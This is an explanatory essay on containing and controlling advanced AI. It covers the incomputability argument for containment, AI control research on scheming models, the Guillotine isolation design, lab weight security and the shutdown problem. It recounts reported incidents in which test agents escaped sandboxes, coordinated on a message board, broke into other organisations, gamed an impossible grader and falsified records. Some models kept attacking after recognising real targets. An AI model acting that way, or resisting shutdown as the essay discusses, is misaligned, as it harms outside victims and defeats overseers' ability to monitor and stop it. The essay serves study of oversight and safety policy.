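1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world. If T finishes, HaltHarm goes on to do something that harms people.
3. Ask the checker whether HaltHarm is harmful. T cannot hurt anybody by itself, so the right answer is "yes" if T finishes and "no" if T runs forever.
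4. The answer therefore reveals whether T finishes. Because T and I could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so the checker cannot exist.

For example, T could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists. T finishes only if the conjecture is false, so a perfect harm-checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture to determine whether this short program was dangerous.

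Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from arbitrary programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program that a computer can run. Predicting its behaviour would then be as hard as predicting the behaviour of programs in general, so they conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable".

### What the proof leaves open

The press release from the Max Planck Society, where two of the researchers worked, was headlined *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The theorem is much narrower. Alfonseca and colleagues assume a perfect box, in which experts test the machine to decide whether to let it out, and the theorem rules out a universal and infallible test for making that decision. It doesn't address whether the walls would hold. A bunker under concrete would contain any program, without anyone having to predict what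 the program would do.

A month after the paper appeared, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University published a *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It points out that keepers need to check only the program they are confining, not every possible program. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints one sentence and stops is perfectly predictable, and engineers have proved important properties of much larger programs, including an operating system.

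The "busy beaver," an example Alfonseca and colleagues used themselves, illustrates the point. It is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of a given size for a very simple type of computer. No single method can identify the busy beaver for every size. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about 40 programs with five internal states were still unresolved. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled all the remaining five-state cases, some with proofs made for a single program, and confirmed that the known record-holder, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, is the five-state busy beaver.

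Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that such verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think a superintelligence would be too general for it. CSER replies that engineers could build a very capable AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Nobody builds the leading systems that way today. Agents with a command line routinely write and run new programs, so the assumption of generality fits them fairly well.

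A time limit gets around the halting problem even for an agent that calls a neural network repeatedly. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, note that a network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output, so a single pass always finishes. An agent that keeps calling the network might never stop, but a counter can force it to stop after a set number of steps. The keepers can then run the agent up to that limit and see what it does. If the input has a fixed length of L bits, they could in principle test all 2ᴸ possible inputs.

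In practice, the keepers could not check every possible input. An input of only 300 bits, less than a line of text, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A time limit makes it possible to determine what the program will output, but not what a person will do with that output a week later, after the program has stopped.

The keeper can also refuse any program that has not been proved safe. The proof's definition of containment requires the keeper to let every harmless program run, and that requirement makes the task impossible. A checker that answers only "proved safe" or "refused" does not have to solve the halting problem. It will turn away many harmless programs, including some whose safety nobody will ever prove, but it need not let any harmful ones through. Melo and colleagues describe a similar filter for individual answers,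 in which a second program, the judge, inspects each answer and replaces any it does not approve with a bland, approved one. They add that engineers could build an unlimited number of safe systems from parts already proved safe.

All of this requires a judge that can recognise harm, and Melo and colleagues call defining such a judge the main difficulty. Alfonseca and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming a perfectly reliable set of control strategies. But it would remain even if the halting problem were easy to solve, because nobody has written a mathematical definition of harm to people that covers a drug design or a piece of advice.

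Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that a fallible checker could have an arbitrarily small error rate. This is more encouraging for ordinary software than for a hostile superintelligence. A checker that is wrong about one program in a billion is excellent when programs arrive at random, but not when a capable system is searching for the one that gets through. The average error rate then doesn't measure the danger, which depends on whether the system or its keepers are better at finding flaws.

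### How much time confinement buys

Several of the same writers still think a box is worth having. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) proposed a protocol meant only to delay harm from a superintelligence while people benefited from it, and he has since written that it might give researchers "a little more time". Armstrong calls a confined question-answerer "strictly safer" than an AI that can act freely, though it is not safe. Babcock and colleagues also saw containment as a stopgap.

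Their case is strongest for systems of roughly human ability, which have no large advantage in persuasion or in finding flaws. *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely*, a forum post, argues that containment makes experiments possible within a certain range of intelligence, and that these experiments would teach researchers how to build something safer. *Option control* says that pessimism about boxing superintelligence has led people to neglect what confinement could do in this range. On full superintelligence it is close to Yudkowsky's view, because it doubts that humans with only weak AI helpers could reliably block every path to a takeover.

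Keepers can use the box for only a limited time because small risks of escape add up. If each experiment carries a 1% chance of escape, the chance of at least one escape is about 10% over ten experiments and more than 99% over 500. Keepers who expect the box to fail eventually should therefore use the system sparingly and for the questions that matter most.

Some philosophers go further and argue that a box can make matters worse. If a failure is certain eventually, and failures do more damage as systems become more powerful, then a barrier that prevents the early, minor failures ensures that the first one is serious. The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that the keepers learn nothing while they go on making the system stronger. Researchers who study failed escape attempts inside the box get the warning that a minor failure would have given, without the damage. The argument does apply to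 a company that takes each month without an incident as a reason to train a larger model.

The keepers would also have to know when a system was about to become too capable for its enclosure. Abilities are uneven, so a system that is no better than its keepers at reasoning about people may be far better at finding software flaws. *Option control* adds that a hostile system might deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities, so that the keepers would be most confident in the enclosure just as it stopped being adequate.

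## The case for using AI under close watch: AI control research

AI companies already give capable models real work without knowing what those models would do if they had a good chance to act against their makers. AI control researchers look for ways to get that work safely even from a misaligned model. Their approach took shape from late 2023, when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published its first AI control experiments. *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, an essay Redwood published soon afterwards, argues that companies should arrange a model's work so that the model could not cause a disaster even if it tried.

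### Planning for a disloyal model

They worry most about scheming, in which a model deliberately works towards taking power and hides this from its developers. Developers have two defences. Alignment, in this context, means making sure that the model isn't scheming. Control means making sure that a scheming model would be unable to defeat the safeguards. A disaster caused by scheming requires both defences to fail, so:

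chance of disaster = chance that the model is scheming × chance that a scheming model gets past the safeguards

If a model has a one in ten chance of scheming, and a scheming model has a one in ten chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance of both is 1%. Nobody can yet measure the first chance confidently, because a scheming model would behave well in tests to seem trustworthy. The second depends on the model's abilities and the safeguards, both of which engineers can test.

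Companies that take security seriously already limit the harm a dishonest employee could do. A bank, for example, can't be certain that every employee is honest, so it requires a second signature on large payments. Redwood Research wants AI companies to treat their own models as possible insider threats too, except for models too weak to scheme successfully. The essay puts GPT-4 in that group.

The essay also counts catching a scheming model as a success, on the grounds that clear proof of misalignment would make a shutdown far more likely. Repeated risks add up to near certainty only if the experiments continue even after a scheming model is caught. Suppose that each attempt by a scheming model has a chance s of succeeding, that its developers have a chance c of catching it, and that they shut it down permanently the first time they catch it. The chance that it ever succeeds is then at most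 s/(s + c). If s is 1% and c is 20%, this limit is about 5%, however many attempts the model makes.

The result depends heavily on what the developers do after they catch the model. If they restart it unchanged after nine out of ten catches, the limit rises from 5% to 33%. If they always restart it unchanged, it will eventually succeed. The real figures would also vary, because a model able to wait would act when its odds were better than 1%.

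### How control compares with confinement

| | Confinement | AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the system | It may be hostile, and perhaps far more capable than its keepers | It may be hostile, but its overseers can still roughly measure and match its abilities |
| Useful work | Limited, because a tighter box allows less of it | The purpose of the whole arrangement |
| Evidence of safety | The barrier has no way through | Skilled testers, acting as a hostile model would, fail to cause a disaster |
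| Intended range | Any system in principle, although most supporters expect a box to fail against a superintelligence | The first AI systems that are both very useful and dangerous |

*How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* notes that control researchers put safety ahead of usefulness. They still want both, and a model buried under concrete would provide only safety. They therefore let the model's work reach people and sometimes affect real systems, and they try to make up for this openness with supervision.

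Control also relies on evidence that is easier to collect. People who confine an AI have to show that they have overlooked nothing. A company using control can instead have a team try to defeat its safeguards, fix the weaknesses the team finds and test again. These tests are informative only if the testers are at least as good at finding weaknesses as the model. Redwood Research thinks testers can meet this standard for a while, because they can take their time and learn from their failures, whereas a model that fails once may not get another chance.

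Even so, the organisation has little confidence in very low risk estimates. If tests suggested that a scheming model had less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the organisation would put the real figure at perhaps 5% to 20%, because the testers may have missed something or the model may have concealed what it can do. If there were a 10% chance that the model is scheming, the overall risk would be 0.5% to 2%. That may be much better than deploying the model without safeguards, but it is still a large risk of a catastrophe.

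### Safety cases

A company that wants to use a possibly hostile model could present its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written these. The company must state its claim exactly, break it into parts and give evidence for each, so that an outsider can challenge any part.

For the coding agent that repairs a bank's payment software, the main claim might be that the agent could not cause a serious loss even if it tried. The company could support it as follows:

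- The agent can reach only a copy of the software, with invented accounts. The evidence is an inspection of the network rules and a record of failed attempts to get past them.
- An engineer reads every change before the bank installs it. The evidence is how often reviewers found faults that testers had planted in earlier changes.
- If something still goes wrong, staff can stop the agent and restore the accounts before customers lose money. The evidence is a timed rehearsal.

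This argument holds only for this job. If the bank later connects the agent to live accounts, the first point becomes false and the company needs a new safety case. The company would also need one for a more capable model, because reviewers who catch one model's faults may miss those of a better model.

Barnett and Scher cite a sequence of arguments that developers could use as models improve. Developers would first argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe. Once that is no longer true, they would argue that their control measures would prevent one, and later that the model is aligned. Finally, they would defer to the AI's own judgment. Control therefore has to work until someone can make a convincing argument that the model is aligned.

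Researchers have only begun to write safety cases for AI control. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case* describes many of the possible failures as far-fetched and warns that companies could end up "polishing brass on the Titanic", but it also says the exercise led to a much better understanding of control. It concludes that every leading AI company and relevant government body should probably have at least one person working through the details. Governments could go further and require a safety case before a company runs a powerful model. They would then need their own reviewers, because the company writing the case profits if it is accepted.

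### Why control still needs a boundary and an off-switch

The bank's safety case already combines a boundary, supervision and a way to stop the agent, and each compensates for weaknesses in the others. Supervision needs the boundary, for example, because reviewers cannot check changes the agent makes outside the systems they can see. Redwood Research's examples of unacceptable outcomes are a model that breaks into the company's data centre and one that copies its weights out of the company, which could then no longer supervise the copy.

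The off-switch matters because detecting a problem does not stop it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the need both to know whether AI systems are doing what people intend and to intervene when they are not.

Confinement also needs supervision, because a confined AI is useful only if its work leaves the facility, and somebody has to check that work. A treaty or licensing system could put data centres under guard without providing this check, since inspectors who count chips do not read a model's output.

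Companies are combining these measures. The Axios article *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes OpenAI and Anthropic using AI to watch other AI and alert staff. OpenAI rebuilt its system for pausing suspicious activity after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic can pause a risky action while people review it.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests of models before release, several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. If that continues, companies will have to rely more on restricting what a model can access, which will sacrifice some of the usefulness that control was meant to preserve.

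### How long control could last

Supporters of control do not expect it to contain a superintelligence. Control relies on oversight by people and by weaker AI systems they trust. If the model becomes too much more capable than these overseers, they can neither recognise a dangerous action nor test their safeguards properly. Redwood Research therefore aims to control what it calls "transformatively useful" AI, meaning systems that could substantially reduce the risk from later AI, for example by greatly speeding up safety research. It hopes these systems will help people solve alignment before control stops working.

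How much help they can give depends partly on how long the period lasts. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, an introduction to MIRI's views, expect AI to move quickly from human-level generality to superintelligence. They cite the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Go is an imperfect guide, because a program can play against itself millions of times and the rules settle who has won. Safety research has no such clear test of success, and some experiments take time however clever the researcher is. But if a model became superhuman at the skills needed to defeat its overseers before it became good at alignment research, control would fail before it had produced useful alignment research.

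In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, said he expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years and a "phase shift" as models passed human intelligence. He thought the leading companies' broadly similar safety plans could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that control addresses the main danger, even while control works. Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* accepts 2% to 20% as a sensible estimate of the chance that early, roughly human-level AI schemes successfully, but attributes most of the risk to the stronger systems that follow. Wentworth expects early AI to produce plausible but wrong alignment research. A company's researchers, unable to check it safely on a real superintelligence, would believe they had solved the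 problem and go ahead. This could happen without the early model scheming, so control measures that look for sabotage might find nothing wrong.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that these were real limitations, but that preventing early systems from escaping or sabotaging research still deserved a substantial share of safety work, perhaps a fifth. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had traced their disagreement to how likely early scheming is and how hard it is to fix, and that neither had yet argued the point properly. Wentworth's scenario is a good reason to also fund ways of checking AI-written research, but it does not make an AI secretly sabotaging a laboratory's work any less dangerous.

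### Whether control encourages a race

Barnett and Scher of MIRI also have a political worry. They discuss control as one step in the safety plan of a US national project racing to build superintelligence, and they doubt that anyone understands AI well enough to write and follow a safe enough plan in the near future. They argue that noticing and solving problems takes time, so racing "sets us up to solve only the easiest problems". If so, each generation of models would look manageable until one was not, and control could give a company or government grounds to keep going when it ought to stop.

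A commenter on Wentworth's essay objected more directly that if control lets developers get useful research out of AI, they will use it to build superintelligence at least as eagerly as to make it safe, and the gap between capabilities and safety might widen. One reply was that this objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options, including most alignment plans that do not involve a pause, and that control "isn't a complete game plan and doesn't claim to be". Another participant suggested that control might help safety research more than capabilities research, because a scheming model would have more reason to sabotage safety work. Others were unsure, since a model might also have reason to sabotage capabilities work if a more powerful successor would replace it.

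The reply successfully defends control as a research subject, but a company could still misuse the results. Safeguards that only prevent disasters usually slow a company down a little, but techniques that get good work out of an unreliable model let it move faster, and a company under competitive pressure will probably do so. Outside limits on training would reduce that danger, so control is more compatible with MIRI's draft treaty than the dispute between their supporters suggests. The treaty would let companies keep running existing models, and somebody would have to watch them. Catching a model scheming might also do more to persuade governments to halt than any theoretical argument.

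### Four questions of fact

People who favour treaties, shutdown laws, tight confinement or control disagree partly about values, such as how much power officials should have and how much risk is worth taking for new medicines. They also disagree about four matters that evidence could help to settle:

1. **Does isolation hold in practice?** Control researchers need it to hold against models of about human ability. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to fail against anything much more capable.
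2. **Will an AI system let people switch it off?** A shutdown is much simpler if the system does nothing to prevent it.
3. **Does cutting off software, networks, chips or power stop a system in time?** The AI Kill Switch Act and its British counterparts depend on this, as does any plan to catch a scheming model and then stop it.
4. **Can governments bring all large-scale AI under supervision?** MIRI's treaty needs the answer to be close to yes. A company can control its own models whatever the answer, but it cannot protect anyone from a less careful developer elsewhere.

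## Whether isolation holds in practice

In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached the open internet and broke into other organisations' computers, although all three companies had meant to keep them offline. OpenAI's agents got through a barrier, while Anthropic's and Meta's used connections that people had left open by mistake. None of these test environments was nearly as strict as the strictest designs researchers have proposed.

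### A computer designed for a hostile model

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) describes a computer for running a model that may be trying to escape. The design starts from the hypervisor, the software cloud companies use to keep customers' programs apart on one machine. An ordinary hypervisor shares a processor with the programs it supervises, and the shared parts can leak information between them, much like Lampson's covert channels. Guillotine instead gives the supervising software its own processor cores and memory, with no wiring connecting the model to them. The supervisor can pause the model, read and change its memory, run it one step at a time or cut its power.

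The model cannot use a network, a disk or an AI chip directly. It leaves each request in a small area of shared memory. The supervisor examines the request, carries it out if it looks reasonable and returns the result.

Guillotine has no permanent air gap. In normal use the model communicates with the outside world through the supervisor, and the restrictions tighten if something looks wrong:

| Level | What happens |
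|---|---|
| Standard | The model sends and receives through the supervisor. |
| Probation | The supervisor limits what passes, or records more of it. |
| Severed | The model loses all contact but keeps its power, so that staff can examine it. |
| Offline | The power goes off and switches physically disconnect the cables. |
| Decapitation | The facility damages its own cables, so that somebody has to replace them. |
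| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the hardware. |

Seven administrators control the isolation level. Any three can tighten it, but five must agree to loosen it. A model trying to talk its way out would therefore have to persuade five administrators. It would also have to persuade five to prevent tightening, because any three it failed to persuade could still tighten the isolation. If the supervisor and the administrators' console lose contact, the machine goes offline automatically.

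Guillotine is a proposal, and its designers assume that somebody else will supply the hardest part, a detector that can recognise misbehaviour. They also plan for a model in use, not one still in training. Their special hardware protects only the chips on which the model runs. The model would reach an agent's sandbox through the supervisor, as it would any other device, and the supervisor would have to judge whether each command was harmless.

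Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that all this would make models more expensive to run. They want the law to require such machines for the riskiest models, with in-person inspections, and to reduce the liability of companies that comply.

### How well laboratories protect their weights

A facility also has to keep thieves out. RAND's 2024 study of weight theft defines five security levels by the attackers a laboratory could resist. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the first level, SL1, stops only amateurs. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and SL5 is meant to protect a laboratory that a state has made a priority target. The study lists 38 kinds of attack, which Nevo says in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* include bribery, extortion, armed break-in and military takeover.

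AI companies do not publish their security levels, but on the available evidence they appear to be well short of SL5. The FAR.AI speaker mentions that some laboratories still kept weights on researchers' laptops, whereas RAND's scheme allows no copies on personal devices from SL2 upwards. The first version of a detailed standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. It is meant to protect against attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known. Nevo, who led the RAND study, does not expect market forces alone to bring companies to SL5. In July 2026 OpenAI's own test agents, starting from inside the company's network, gained full administrator access to a research cluster, which a laboratory ready for an attack by a hostile state should have been able to prevent.

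Even SL5 would leave gaps. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the know-how for building better AI is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can pass on parts of it in a short conversation. Mickens and colleagues note that RAND's security levels address theft but not a model that misbehaves inside its sandbox.

### What OpenAI's sandbox was meant to prevent

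OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, and on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

Each agent had its own sandbox and was supposed to work separately from the others. According to OpenAI's technical report, the network controls around the sandboxes were meant to prevent uncontrolled outgoing traffic, contact with forbidden sites and activity that staff could not trace. But the agents needed ordinary software packages, so OpenAI let them download these from a shared internal server that could reach the internet. The company considered this safer than letting every sandbox contact public sites.

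OpenAI had left out several safeguards that its public products have. It left out classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous hacking, because they would have stopped the models from attempting the test, and OpenAI wanted to measure the most the models could do. The agents also lacked the instructions that encourage OpenAI's public coding agent to stay within bounds, and the second model that reviews that agent's risky actions.

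OpenAI also did not run its chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. This omission is harder to justify, because a monitor that only reads and raises an alarm does not lower a model's score. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on its employees' use of coding agents more than on research.

### From a note to a break-in

The trouble began in training, about two months before the attack.

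| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a stray file to the shared server, the first known case. |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server. Around this time, one internal team notices both the notes and the forbidden access. |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the server. |
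| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to an ExploitGym run but advise that it need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | The server fails under the agents' activity. Staff discover the intrusion, block the flaws they know about and rebuild the server. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
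| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach. |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to start stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its involvement public. |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know of its own role in the breach.

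The agents got out by using previously unknown flaws in the shared server. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the July message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model. OpenAI found that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

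Most of these agents were stuck on impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these. The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that an automatic grader would read their work and reject the shortcut. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader made no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that none of this improved the agents' scores.

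Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' written reasoning, found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. Some refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Fortune (2026) had reported earlier, in July, that the AI did not know it was hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

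### What outside investigators could check

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They took no payment from OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts, but they worked under tight limits:

- They had six days at OpenAI's offices.
- OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all their data came from the last week of it. The earlier events in training and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network were outside their remit.
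- They could not judge OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs.
- They could not question the main model.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used that model.

There was so much data that the investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of it. They caught the model making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them.

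These limits matter more for questions about confinement than for the account of the attack, which rests on messages the investigators could trace to the agents that wrote them. Outsiders must rely mainly on OpenAI's explanation of why nobody acted on the early warnings and its judgment of whether better safeguards would have worked.

The two accounts seem to conflict about falsified records. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed to falsify the record of an agent's actions affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. Wijk and colleagues found falsified results in about 7% of the transcripts they received, though all were small tests and easy to spot. Babcock and colleagues defined containment to include ensuring that what testers observe is genuine, so by their definition the sandbox failed in a second way, even if the damage was slight.

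### Where the confinement failed

OpenAI blocked the sandboxes from the internet but connected them to a package server that was not blocked. Applying Lampson's rule that a confined program may call only confined or trusted programs would have exposed the problem. The server was not confined, and OpenAI trusted it without making it secure enough to withstand attacks from its own users.

Guillotine would have sent every request to the server through a supervisor, but the supervisor would still have had to pick out a harmful request from thousands of ordinary ones. Guillotine machines also reject connections from each other to stop models from working together. That rule alone would not prevent two models from leaving messages for each other on a third machine that both can use.

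A real air gap would have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI could have copied the necessary packages onto a server with no outside connection, though this would have been less convenient. It has since removed the package server from that research environment. It has also barred high-risk work from any direct or indirect route to the internet, except a restricted service that supplies stored web content.

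The shared server also let the agents pool their efforts. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.5% chance of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.995¹²⁰⁰, or 99.8%, and that agent can share the flaw with all the others by posting it. A sandbox that would probably hold any one of these agents could therefore be almost certain to fail against the group.

People had several chances to stop this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. The team that noticed the notes and the internet access in late May saw the essential problem, but the leaders who handled the July failure did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. They treated the intrusion as a set of server flaws and repaired them. Agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuild.

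The delay may also have made the research model more dangerous. OpenAI had trained it while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. Training rewards whatever gets a task done, so a gap in a training environment, unlike one in an ordinary network, can teach a model to look for others. OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common over one of the training runs behind the model.

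### Tests that nobody had sealed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that the company's Claude models broke into three organisations during tests. Anthropic found these cases among 141,006 test runs. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that ran the test environment.

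Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. A research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic had reached two of the victims by then, and neither had noticed anything.

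Anthropic at first called this mainly an operational failure, but changed its mind after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. In a fuller assessment in September, it found that Mythos 5 kept attacking even as the signs that the network was real became clearer, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The company now blames recklessness and biased reasoning as well as the open connection. It also found a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. METR has agreed to investigate all four, with much wider access than it had at OpenAI, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

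In early August Meta disclosed that one of its models had also hacked another company during a test that Irregular ran. The News' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying that this was the same fault Anthropic had reported and involved no "sandbox escape". In a letter to Meta, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) named the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and questioned how the company authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

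Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's study of weight theft, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Even people who had helped write a leading guide to AI security could leave a connection open without noticing.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also found that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken harmful action against real people and organisations during its own tests. One agent invented online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards to see the models' full abilities. It contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. An official facility of the kind Hausenloy and colleagues propose would have to run similar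 tests, and would be similarly tempted to make them realistic.

### Whether ordinary precautions are enough

These cases support the encouraging view that confinement failed because people had not really tried it. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In its later experiments, adding the instructions and software that surround its public products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged many of the dangerous ones.

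The results are plausible, but OpenAI used hindsight to improve the monitors in its review of past training and test runs, so the monitors will probably do better on this kind of attack than on an unfamiliar one. Alerts also help only if staff act on them. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to the right test but let the test continue. OpenAI's new rule addresses that mistake by requiring staff to pause a test after a severe alert unless they can quickly show that the alert is false.

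A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when a company runs many agents. If 20,000 agents each had a 1% chance of trying to break out, about 200 would try. Cutting the chance to 0.01% would leave two attempts on average, and an 86% chance of at least one. The safeguards would make an attack by hundreds of agents much less likely, but the sandbox would still have to contain the few that tried.

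Anthropic's tests show how monitors can fail. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught behaviour like that in its incidents. But monitors that reviewed the written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, the most worrying of the three Anthropic has studied closely, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled them too. OpenAI's agents mostly wrote down their plans openly, but a monitor that relies on this will be less useful against a model whose written reasoning is misleading or absent. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

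Better training may offset some of this. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Even the lower rate is far too high to rely on training without a barrier. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they could behave better or worse on a real network.

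For models of about today's ability, the evidence favours strengthening isolation over giving up on it, since an offline test environment with live monitoring would probably have prevented every one of these break-ins. The evidence is a much weaker guide to stronger models. OpenAI's agents found several flaws that neither the company nor the server's makers had known about, and nobody has shown that a much better-built sandbox would be free of such flaws. More careful operation also does not answer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about superintelligence, which does not depend on operators being careless.

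A company also cannot avoid the problem by never releasing its strongest models. Axios reported in November 2026 that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The attack on Hugging Face supports this, since the model that led it was never meant to leave OpenAI and ran with fewer safeguards than the products OpenAI sells.

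## Whether an AI system will accept being switched off

An off-switch is easier to rely on if the AI system does nothing to stop people from using it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the best-known reason to expect resistance: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the fuller version from Russell's book *Human Compatible*. A machine whose job is to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off on the way. If it is intelligent enough to understand this, it has a reason to disable the switch, even without a survival instinct. The same is true of a machine whose job is to cure cancer or calculate the digits of pi.

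### How far the argument reaches

Russell applied this argument to "more or less *any* definite objective", and the philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, challenges it by focusing on the exceptions that "more or less" allows. An assistant that wants to fetch coffee and also wants to respect its owner's wishes has reasons both to resist shutdown and to accept it, and Russell's argument does not settle which will win. The argument is weaker still when the stakes are highest, because a catastrophe would ruin most goals that involve people. Anyone who expects a system to resist shutdown on its way to causing human extinction must therefore assume that it cares very little about people. Thorstad gives the example of a pet dog that does not always obey, but drops what it is eating when told to and will not eat its owner.

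Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to formalise the argument mathematically in 2023. They assumed that a system is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its behaviour in training. In an unfamiliar situation, each goal that favours shutting down can then have many equally likely counterparts that favour carrying on, so resistance becomes more likely than shutting down. Thorstad rejects the assumption because current models apply what they learn in one case to others. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never encountered one.

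Thorstad is right that Russell's argument gives a reason for a system to resist shutdown but doesn't show that every system will. But people want off-switches mainly for misaligned systems, which nobody can count on to respect their owners' wishes.

### The off-switch game

Russell and three colleagues looked for a kind of machine that would have a reason to leave its switch alone. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a machine that is considering some act. The act's value to a person is U, which may be positive or negative. The machine wants only what is good for the person, but it does not know U exactly. It has three choices:

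- It can act at once, bypassing the person. On average this is worth E[U], the expected value of U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the act and waiting. The person then either allows the act or switches the machine off.

A person who judges perfectly allows the act when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The result is U or 0, whichever is larger, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than E[U] or 0. If the machine thinks the act might be either good or bad, deferring is strictly better than acting without asking or switching itself off. The machine treats a press of the switch as information about what the person wants. If the person pressed it at random, deferring would never beat the better of the other two choices.

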